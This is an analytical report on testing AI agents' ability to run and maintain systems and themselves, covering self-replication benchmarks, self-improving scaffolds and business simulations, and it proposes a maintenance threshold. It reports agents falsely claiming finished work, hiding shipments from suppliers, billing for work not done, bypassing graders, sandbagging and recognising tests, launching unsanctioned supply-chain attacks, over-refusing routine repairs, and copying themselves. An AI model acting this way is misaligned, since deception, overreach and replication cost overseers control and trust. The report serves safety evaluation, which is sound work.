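The models did well where an interface was clearly defined, such as on cloud companies' websites. They failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up agents that would keep running reliably. The second weakness matters more for self-maintenance. Some scores may understate ability, because models sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. AISI also saw models claim to have completed tasks they had not started. An agent that did this when renewing its own credentials would soon lose access to its accounts.

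AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping access. AISI considers them unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. These figures are more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

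Like METR's 2023 tests, RepliBench gives better evidence of inability than of ability, so it becomes less informative as scores rise. It also provides little evidence about maintenance. In AISI's published example of a task about keeping access, the agent follows a fixed specification to build a system for coordinating several machines, which is installation rather than maintenance.

Pan and colleagues tested the whole process at once by giving each of their 32 systems ten attempts to create a separate, running copy of itself, without telling it how. Success rates rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models could do few of the key steps, although those models ranked higher on many public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies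 published too little about their scaffolds for others to reproduce the tests.

The set-up probably explains much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues used openly available models, so no security measures protected the weights. The system already had access to the target machine and didn't have to pay for it. For safety, the researchers ran the experiment in containers (isolated environments) on one physical server. An attempt counted as a success once the copy's model and scaffold were running and answering queries, so a copy that ran out of disk space an hour later would still have counted.

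The study is still better evidence than separate tasks are that agents can get model weights, an inference server and a scaffold working together. Some systems managed this despite missing tools, a restricted network and little disk space. Others stopped conflicting programs. On a machine that also runs the agent's own model, doing so could easily shut the agent down.

### Agents that edit their own scaffold

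Agents can already improve their own scaffolds in experiments that protect them from their mistakes. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for a coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on test scores instead. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) says the Darwin Gödel Machine started with a simple agent that could only run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it edit its own code, and tests the new version on coding tasks. It adds each new version to the archive, so later rounds can build on any of them.

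The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on a subset of SWE-bench from 20% to 50%, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). Another system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, went from 17% to 53% on a different subset. A 2026 successor reached 78.3% on a set of 60 tasks. The tasks and models differ too much for these figures to show a trend. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine's underlying models stayed fixed, so its gains came from changes to the agent's code.

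Newer systems choose their edits more carefully. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses, ranks an agent by how well its descendants perform. A similar ranking could help a maintainer avoid technical debt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticises earlier methods for basing each edit on a single attempt at a single task, and bases its own edits on controlled comparisons. The method evolved a scaffold with a Qwen model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then used that scaffold to score 96.9% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. This suggests a scaffold can still work after a change of model, though a strong model might have scored well with a simpler scaffold too.

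In these experiments a bad edit does little damage because the archive still holds the earlier versions and the researchers' software decides which ones to use. AIDE², another 2026 system, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. The researchers in effect supply the independent standby. An agent working on its own would have to build that protection and then avoid damaging it.

Live-SWE-agent comes closer to self-maintenance because it changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while working. But its developers tested it on resolving software issues, which shows whether the changes help with the current patch, not whether the altered scaffold would still work well months later. High coding scores are also weak evidence of how well the agent handles alerts or backups, so an edit that raised those scores could make it worse at other parts of its job.

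### Staying coherent for a simulated year

Longer tests of agents' memory have mostly used business simulations. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but a run lasted more than 20 million tokens, and results varied widely.

The current version is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business. It gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It must also pay a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it misses the fee more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has tools for notes and reminders. The score is the agent's final bank balance.

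GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much. The gap may have more to do with business sense than with memory, since Andon Labs found that the top models used their tools at a steady rate all year. That is good evidence that current agents can stay on task through thousands of messages, although a run's 3,000 to 6,000 messages amount to only about 8 to 16 per simulated day.

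The notes can also preserve bad decisions. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. By its own standards, the agent was working correctly, and the policy may have helped its score. But such a note can turn one choice into a standing rule, as a mistaken note about a payment alert would.

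In Vending-Bench 2, the agent's notes, tools and model never break, and someone else pays for the model. A run costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Both models' simulated earnings would easily cover those costs, but agents have done much worse with real customers.

### Paying the bills with real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and used about $2,800 worth of model output, or roughly $130 per agent per day, even though almost all of them chose to sit idle most of the time. One agent sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and the company immediately cancelled them.

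Newer models still lost money in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each ran five businesses for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting. All 15 made a loss, ranging from $18 to $503, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but sold nothing. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the result mainly shows that these agents had no quick way to cover their costs.

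In a longer experiment that went no better, Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a San Francisco shop with $100,000 and three employees. After about four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Nearly half of that was rent, at $7,500 a month, which an agent that only had to pay for servers wouldn't have. One employee told the New York Times that the agent forgets things and couldn't manage without people.

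These results suggest that earning a lawful income would be a serious obstacle for an agent without an owner to pay its bills, perhaps a bigger one than installing software.

### What has been tested together

The tests combine the components in very different ways.

| Test | Components the agent handled | Duration | What others provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's RepliBench | Weights, computing power, credentials and money, in separate tasks | Separate short projects | Simulated services and a closed environment |
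| Self-replication test by Pan and colleagues | Weights, inference server and scaffold together | Until the copy answered; two hours at most for the largest models | Machine, access and network |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and successors | Scaffold | Many rounds of edits | Model, archive and evaluation |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Memory and simulated money together | One simulated year | Model, scaffold and a working memory store |
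| Make Me a Million-Bench | Real money and a website together | 77 hours | Model, bank account and hosting |
| Andon Labs' shop | Memory and real money together | About four months so far | Model, premises and staff |

The only components these tests combine over a long period are memory and money, which the agent used to run a business without having to repair the systems behind them. Pan and colleagues combined weights, inference server and scaffold, but tested only installation. Agents have handled credentials mainly in separate tasks or through accounts that people had already opened.

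Live-operations tests include network and hardware faults, but these affect somebody else's service while the agent's own model keeps running elsewhere. No public test seems to cover the worked example, where an agent updates the server it is running on and has to recover if the update fails.

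## How reliable must repairs be for a system to run unattended for months?

If a system needs 20 repairs a month and any failed repair stops it for good, an agent has to get about 99.7% of them right for an even chance of keeping the system running for a year. The agent can succeed much less often if it notices and undoes most of its failed repairs. The 20 repairs a month and the success rates below are illustrative, not measured, and a small website might need far fewer.

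### When every repair has to work

If each repair succeeds with probability p, and no repair affects the outcome of another, then two in a row succeed with probability p × p, and n in a row with probability pⁿ. At twenty repairs a month, n reaches 240 in a year.

| Success rate per repair (p) | Average failures in 240 repairs | Chance of a year with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 | About 1 in 100 billion |
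| 99% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 99.7% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 99.9% | 0.24 | 79% |

A 99% success rate for repairs would be excellent in a company with an engineer on call, who would have to step in two or three times a year. With nobody on call, the first failed repair ends the run, so half of all runs end within about three and a half months. At a 90% success rate, half end within about ten days.

### Catching failed repairs

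Most failed repairs don't have to be fatal. The agent may see that orders are still failing, restore the previous version and try something else. Let d be the share of failed repairs that the agent catches and undoes, and suppose it eventually fixes the fault in all of those cases. Only the failures it misses are then fatal:

chance of surviving n faults = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.97, 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.3%, of faults are fatal, and the agent has about a 49% chance of lasting the year. It fails ten times as often as an agent with p = 0.99 that never catches its failures, but is about five times as likely to last the year. If each retry carries the same risk of an unnoticed failure as the first attempt, the 49% falls to 45%.

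In the formula, halving the share of repairs that fail has the same effect as halving the share of failures that go unnoticed, but the second is often easier. To raise its first-attempt success rate from 90% to 99.7%, an agent would have to fail about 35 times less often, including on kinds of fault it has never seen. To catch a failed repair, it only has to detect that the service is still broken, without knowing why. A simple rule, such as rolling back if errors haven't fallen after ten minutes, works for faults with many different causes.

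For an even chance of lasting the year, an agent would need these combinations:

| First attempts that succeed | Failed repairs the agent must catch and undo |
|---|---|
| 25% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 98.6% |
| 90% | 97.1% |
| 99% | 71% |

The 25% row matches the share of inference and serving tasks that OpenAI's agents finished unaided, although those were coding tasks and not necessarily repairs. Raising first-attempt success from 25% to 90% barely reduces how reliably failures must be caught, so good checks are essential unless an agent's first attempts are almost perfect.

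Current agents seem far from catching 97% of their failures by their own judgment. In Incident-Arena, they recognised at most 8% of the repairs they had left incomplete. On a live service, a returning alert would expose some of the rest. Checks are also less useful if an agent works around them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in tests by METR (2026).

### Ord's half-life model

Time horizons usually describe 50% success, which is far too low for this purpose. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a simple way to convert them in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. For a task of length t and a half-life of h:

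chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This may be because a long task consists of many smaller ones that must all succeed. If so, a good fit to this pattern suggests that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

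The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. This multiplier is 0.32 for 80% success and 0.0145, or about one seventieth, for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore have a horizon of about 13 hours at 80% and about 35 minutes at 99%. The 40-hour figure is another illustrative input, close to the figure reported in the press for GPT-6 Astra.

In this model, the chance of avoiding a failure depends only on the work's total length. If each of the 240 repairs would take a skilled person two hours, completing them all is as hard as completing one 480-hour task. An agent would need a 50% horizon of 480 hours for an even chance. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would have to get through 12 half-lives, so its chance would be about 1 in 4,000. METR wouldn't count the repairs as one long task, but their risks still add up if the agent can't recover from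 a failure.

### Why the measured 80% horizons are shorter

METR's measured 80% horizons provide a test of the model. The table uses METR's first estimate for each AI model, as reported by Ord, The Decoder and, for GPT-5, the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon measured by METR | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
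| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

Ord considered the gap between the half-life model's predictions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results small enough to be noise, but the gaps for later AI models are much larger. These models fail more often than predicted on short tasks and less often on long ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The half-life model would predict about 21% (0.46 squared) on tasks twice as long, but the agents succeeded on 35%.

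In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as a task goes on. For AI agents it was about 0.6. With that shape, an agent that succeeds at 50% of 40-hour tasks would succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 6 hours, and would reach 99% only on tasks that take 2 minutes.

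The 99% figure is little more than a guess. Ord points out that METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The mismatch could also arise without a falling failure rate, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and its failure rate stays constant within each task. Its 50% horizon across all tasks is about 3 hours, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The true figure is only 40 minutes, because the agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short.

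Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any of METR's logistic curves in which the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. All three models in the table meet that condition, so the mismatch is not proof that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Differences in difficulty between tasks seem a more likely explanation, because GPT-5 consistently solved some tasks near its horizon and consistently failed others.

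The half-life model and a flatter logistic curve predict very different success rates for short repairs. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 97% of two-hour repairs under the half-life model, but on only 85% under a logistic curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's.

### What makes the estimates too gloomy

Many faults are harmless enough that an unattended system can run for months with them, such as a broken image or a slow report. If only one fault in ten could end the run, the number of repairs that matter falls from 240 to 24. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and never catches a failure would then have a 79% chance of lasting the year instead of 9%.

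The estimates are also too pessimistic if each system keeps producing similar faults. Suppose an agent repairs every fault on half of all systems and 98% of faults on the other half, for an average of 99%. It would keep about 50% of systems running for a year, because it would never fail on the first half and would almost always fail at least once on the second. An owner couldn't tell from the average which half their system was in, and would have to test the agent on it. If every system instead gets a random mix of easy and hard faults, the chance of running for a year is still 9%.

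Repeated runs in METR's data suggest that agents are consistent from one attempt at a task to the next. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases an agent's runs of the same task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has handled a kind of fault before is therefore more likely to handle it again than its average success rate suggests.

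### What makes them too hopeful

The same consistency weakens the recovery calculation, which assumes that whenever the agent catches a failed repair, it eventually fixes the fault. If a fault falls in a blind spot, the agent will probably fail on the next attempt for the same reason. Even if the agent can't fix just 1% of faults, there is a 91% chance that at least one will turn up in the year. A rollback may keep the service running in the meantime, but it can't fix an expired certificate or a failing disk.

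Blind spots also make failures harder to catch, because the agent's own tests may have the same ones. Suppose a tenth of all failed repairs are in a blind spot, and the agent's checks catch half of those and 97% of the rest. The overall share caught falls to 92.3%, and with p = 0.9, the chance of lasting a year drops from 49% to 16%. Anyone measuring d should therefore use repairs the agent got wrong, because planted errors may be easier to spot.

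Unnoticed damage can also build up. The calculations assume that repairs are as likely to succeed in December as in January, but in SWE-Maintain, agents did worse on new tasks when their earlier changes had left failing tests behind. If 0.1% of faults are fatal throughout the year, the system has a 79% chance of surviving. If the share rises in equal monthly steps from 0.1% in January to 1.2% in December, the chance is 21%.

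Zhao tested whether the failure rate changes within METR's tasks. If it were constant, succeeding twice on a task would be as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. For the five leading models in METR's older data, succeeding twice was easier. This suggests either that failures become more likely as a task goes on, as they would if errors compounded, or that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. The result is less clear in the newer data, and it disappears for all ten leading models if the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed people on. Neither dataset contained clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model.

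Benchmark success rates may be too high for real work. Naam's 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks was only about 16 minutes. If an agent succeeds at 80% of repairs of that length and makes 20 a month, it would have to catch 98.6% of its failures to have an even chance of running for a year without missing one.

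## How could a maintenance threshold be written and tested?

A maintenance threshold could set a maximum number of faults that an agent may fail to recover from while running a copy of a real service without human help. Testing a strict limit takes about 1,000 different faults. The result still depends on how well testers bring out the model's ability and whether the model behaves as it would outside a test.

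### What the wording has to settle

A maintenance threshold has to specify the type and size of the system, because an agent that keeps a simple website up for a year might wreck a bank's payment system within days. It also has to specify whether the agent maintains the machines that run its own model. A test for replication risk has to include those machines, though a company choosing an agent for overnight repairs can leave them out.

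The length of the test is a poor measure of its difficulty without the number of faults. Six months with two faults could be easier than one week with fifty. The mix of faults matters too, and the test should include false alarms, where the right response is to change nothing.

A threshold that requires "no human help" needs to define help, because an agent might read a public manual, post a question on a forum or pay a contractor. A sensible rule would allow the manual and forbid the other two, because they involve a person doing part of the work during the test.

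Even well-run services have short interruptions, so the definition of failure should allow a limited amount of downtime. It should be stricter about lost customer data. It can set a deadline for fixing regressions, which gives the agent a chance to notice and undo its own mistakes.

Breaches of scope should be judged separately from repairs, in a verdict on whether the agent is fit to work unsupervised. An agent that keeps the ticket company's site running by breaking into a supplier's server has still shown that it can maintain software. Counting that as a failed repair could put the agent below the threshold just when it most needs safeguards.

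The budget can also change the result. METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that amount, the AI is cheaper. In METR's first trial, on a contest to train a language model faster, six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Testers could similarly compare an agent with a human maintenance team by plotting the share of faults each recovers from against what it spends. A company buying an agent might cap the test budget at the human team's cost. A safety test should allow more, because running the model may get cheaper and a thief with stolen weights might be willing to spend more.

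### An illustrative specification

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and no developer or regulator has adopted them. The system is a larger version of the ticket company's website. The first two tests are early indicators for the third.

| | Code-only indicator | Two-week indicator | Full threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A repository of at least 100,000 lines | One copy of a ticket website made of 20 services | Eight copies of the website, plus the machines that run the agent's own model and scaffold |
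| Length | 50 sequences of 20 changes | Two weeks | Six weeks, at about four times the normal pace |
| Faults | Bugs and library updates, described in writing | 50, which the agent learns of only from alerts | 1,000 different ones, 125 per copy, of which 300 arrive through the release pipeline |
| False alarms | None | 5 | 100 |
| Human help | Written requests | None | None |
| Model budget | $500 per sequence | $2,400 a day | $2,400 a day per copy |
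| Result that reaches it | All tests pass at the end of half the sequences | The agent recovers from 45 faults | Fewer than seven unrecovered failures |

An unrecovered failure is any of the following:

- More than 1% of orders fail for over four hours.
- The service permanently loses a customer's order or account.
- A feature that worked before the agent's change is still broken a day later.
- The agent itself stops and does not restart within four hours.

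After recording such a failure, testers would restore that copy so that the remaining faults still count. The daily budget matches OpenAI's figure for what its median researcher's agents used per day in October 2026, at list prices.

If a model reached the full threshold, its developer would tighten security around the weights, test the model's other replication abilities and confirm that it could shut down every running copy of the model.

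The indicators are deliberately easier than the full test, so an agent that fails them is very unlikely to pass it. The two-week result is imprecise, since 45 successes out of 50 are consistent with a true success rate from 78% to 97%, but it is precise enough to decide whether to pay for the full test. The two indicators also pose different obstacles, so a single new ability is less likely to suddenly raise both results. Kinniment and colleagues chose varied tasks in 2023 partly for this reason.

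### Running the test

Testers would start by copying a real service with the owner's permission. They would replace customers' details with invented ones and cut the copy off from the internet, apart from approved downloads. Simulated customers would buy tickets, and stand-ins would replace outside companies such as the payment provider. Before testing any agent, the testers should measure the healthy system and set the limits for orders and response times, as Fu and colleagues did for Incident-Arena. If they set the limits afterwards, they could adjust the pass mark to suit the scores.

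The testers would then write the faults in secret and check each one. Tian and colleagues included a fault in SRE-Marathon only if it caused the intended failure and the system recovered after they removed it. The testers should also run a copy of the service that no agent touches, to find the faults that clear up by themselves. The 300 pipeline faults would look like ordinary changes to code or settings and would pass the service's own tests, as the date-library update did.

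During the run, nobody answers the agent's questions. Machines that the agent can't access record every alert, customer request, command and database change. The testers score the run from these records afterwards, so a second group can repeat the scoring. The agent's own account isn't reliable enough to use for scoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

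A team of experienced engineers who have never seen the service would face one of the eight fault schedules, with someone always on duty and the same alerts, tools and documents as the agent. Testers would use the team's result to judge both the agent and the test itself. The human administrators in DBA-Bench failed far more than 0.3% of the time, so many human teams may not be able to meet that limit. If the engineers left five of their 125 faults unrecovered, the testers should look for faults that nobody could have repaired in time.

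### Why 1,000 faults?

The limit of 0.3% comes from the reliability an agent needs for an even chance of lasting a year with 20 faults a month. If the agent fails to recover from a share q of faults, it gets through n independent faults without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest q that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

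Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. If an agent handles 1,000 faults without failure, its true failure rate is therefore probably below 0.3%. A single system that ran for a year without failure would have had only 240 faults, so the bound would be 1.25%. An agent that failed at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of a second clean year.

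Requiring a perfect result would miss many capable agents, though. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% is well within the limit, but it would handle all 1,000 faults without a failure only 37% of the time. A cautious buyer might accept that, but in a safety test, missing a capable model is a worse mistake than flagging an incapable one.

The table therefore allows up to six failures. An agent exactly at the limit would fail three times on average and would have only about a 3% chance of failing seven or more times. Seven or more failures are therefore good evidence that an agent is less reliable than the threshold requires. One to six failures are inconclusive but should still trigger the safeguards. This rule would cause some false alarms. An agent that failed 1% of the time, and so had a 9% chance of lasting a year, would trigger the safeguards in about 13% of tests.

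Ruling out a weak agent takes much less testing. An agent at the 0.3% limit would have only a 1% chance of two or more unrecovered failures in its first 50 faults, so the testers could plan a check after the 50th fault and stop if they found two or more.

All this assumes that the faults are of different kinds. Agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same kind of problem, so 50 versions each of 20 faults would be closer to 20 trials than to 1,000. If the agent handled every fault, that would then show only that it fails on less than about 14% of kinds. Tian and colleagues built a catalogue of 700 faults for three applications, which suggests that writing 1,000 for one system would be a large but feasible job.

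### What a faster schedule distorts

At a normal pace, each copy would need six months for its 125 faults, but new models arrive faster than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, less than 11 weeks later. A six-week test could finish before the next model replaced the one being tested.

The faster schedule makes faults overlap more. If repairs take two hours and faults arrive at random, a new fault arrives before an earlier repair is finished about 6% of the time at the normal pace and 22% of the time at the faster one. Overlap makes it harder to tell which fault caused an alert. In SRE-Marathon, which had sixty faults an hour, between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one active fault.

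Slow faults are hard to reproduce in a short test. A disk may take four months to fill, and a note in the agent's memory may become misleading only after the system has changed around it. Testers can start with a nearly full disk or move the clock forward to make a certificate expire, but the clock jump gives the agent a clue that the system isn't real. Shortening the schedule also removes the long quiet periods in which an agent might make needless changes and break something that was working.

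A ninth copy could repeat one of the eight schedules at the normal pace. It would finish after the decision, and 125 faults are too few to reveal small differences. But a much worse result at the normal pace would show that the fast test had overstated the agent's ability.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

A low score may only mean that the testers prepared the agent badly. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. Better scaffolds are one form of it, and they raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench tasks tenfold. Because better elicitation might also have raised the scores that Kinniment and colleagues reported in 2023, their results do not set an upper limit on the risk from the models they tested.

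Testers should try several scaffolds, practise on unscored faults, and ask the developer for a version of the model trained for maintenance and one that doesn't refuse the work. In Incident-Arena, models sometimes refused ordinary repairs because their safeguards treated the work as hacking, and Fu and colleagues counted a task as failed if three retries didn't help. This scoring is fair for a customer, who would meet the same refusals, but it understates what someone could do with stolen weights after training the refusals away.

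### Models that recognise the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies beat its predecessors.

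The answers depended heavily on the question. GPT-5.4 usually recognised SWE-bench sessions as tests when asked about their origin, but almost never when asked about their purpose. Questions that worked well for one model could give near-chance results for another. The method also relies on models answering honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested yet.

A model's responses are a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six openly available models distinguished test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign that it had recognized a test. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its responses so often mentioned being tested. The problem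 may be growing, since Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. But in *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. That doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, because the most obviously dangerous scenarios may also look the most like tests. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response, guessed that the testers wanted the task done, and did it.

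These studies mostly concern safe behaviour, whereas the danger for a maintenance test is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. A model might do this if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions. Testers have several ways to look for it:

- They can tell the agent on some copies that it is in a test, say nothing on others, and compare the results.
- They can train the model briefly on practice faults. A large jump after very little training would suggest that the ability was already there.
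- They can compare the test with ordinary work. An agent that repairs most faults for paying customers but fails similar ones in the test needs explaining.
- With access to the model's internals, they can try to suppress its recognition of the test. Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then acted as it did with real users.

Making the test realistic also helps. Fu and colleagues removed formatting and phrasing that might look like a test from their instructions. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. A maintenance test could likewise replay a company's recorded alerts and customer behaviour. But over six weeks, a capable agent would have many chances to notice that its customers aren't real.

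### Leaks, cheating and cost

Once testers publish a fault, it can end up in training data, so each round of testing needs new faults. An outside body should hold these, because a developer that ran the test on its own models could train on the faults, even by accident.

Agents may also attack the grader. Fu and colleagues cite a coding benchmark, SWE-Marathon, in which agents bypassed the grader in 10.2% of attempts. Before using their own tasks, they had hostile agents search the tasks for loopholes. They also treat missing or garbled evidence as a failure. A safety threshold should not do this, because an agent could then appear incapable by destroying the records. The testers should instead discard the affected fault, run a replacement and report the tampering.

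The full test would cost roughly $1.7 million, not including computers or review of the runs. Writing and checking 1,000 faults would cost $600,000 if each took four hours at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for human work in its expenditure study. Model use for nine copies, at about $100,000 each, would add $900,000, and keeping one engineer on duty around the clock for six weeks would add about $150,000. METR capped each run in that study at $10,000, so an independent tester could hardly afford the full test for every new model and would have to screen out most models with the cheap indicators.

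### The case against a single cut-off

Maintenance ability will probably improve gradually, but gradual improvement in repairs can cause a fairly abrupt change in how long a system lasts. With 240 faults a year, an agent that fails to recover from 2% of them has less than a 1% chance of lasting the year. If that failure rate halves three times, to 0.25%, the chance rises to 55%. This is a good reason to put a cut-off somewhere in that range. Its exact position is a matter of choice, because an agent that fails 0.31% of the time is hardly safer than one that fails 0.29% of the time.

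A more serious objection is that people may notice a crossing too late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led Ajeya Cotra of METR to conclude that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated a twofold speed-up, but the plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times was too wide to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. A maintenance test that covered only released models would also detect a crossing late, because it would leave out the unreleased ones.

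An ability threshold also doesn't restrict what agents are allowed to do. A company could let an agent well below the threshold deploy its own changes. Nor does ability make an agent fit to work unsupervised. The persistence that helps an agent recover from a failed repair can also lead it to exceed its limits. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had designed to handle more complex tasks without human help, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

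Tests of fitness can mislead too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulations. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the models' awareness of the simulation could have affected the results. Even so, a score of zero in one kind of test is clearly weak evidence about how a model will behave in another.

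### Graded indicators and real deployments

Testers could publish several measures instead of a single verdict, including how many faults an agent detects, how often it wrongly declares success and how many regressions it leaves behind. OpenAI already reports its agents' research success by task length and type of work, and it argues that AI labs should have to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Separate measures can show uneven progress that a single score hides. But they also let a developer point to whichever measure is still low, unless its policy states in advance what happens at each level.

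Companies could also monitor agents in real use by recording how long they run between human interventions and how often reviewers reject their fixes. The faults would be real, nobody would have to build a copy of the system, and the agents would have less reason to suspect that they were being tested. Naam argues for relying on such data rather than on forecasts from benchmarks.

But companies choose which tasks to give agents and which results to publish, and Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI. If engineers approve every release, deployment records also can't show what the agent would have done without them. The records could still help decide when to run the full test, for example once reviewers change fewer than one fix in a hundred. A sealed copy is a much safer place to find out what the agent does when it works for weeks without anyone approving its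 changes.
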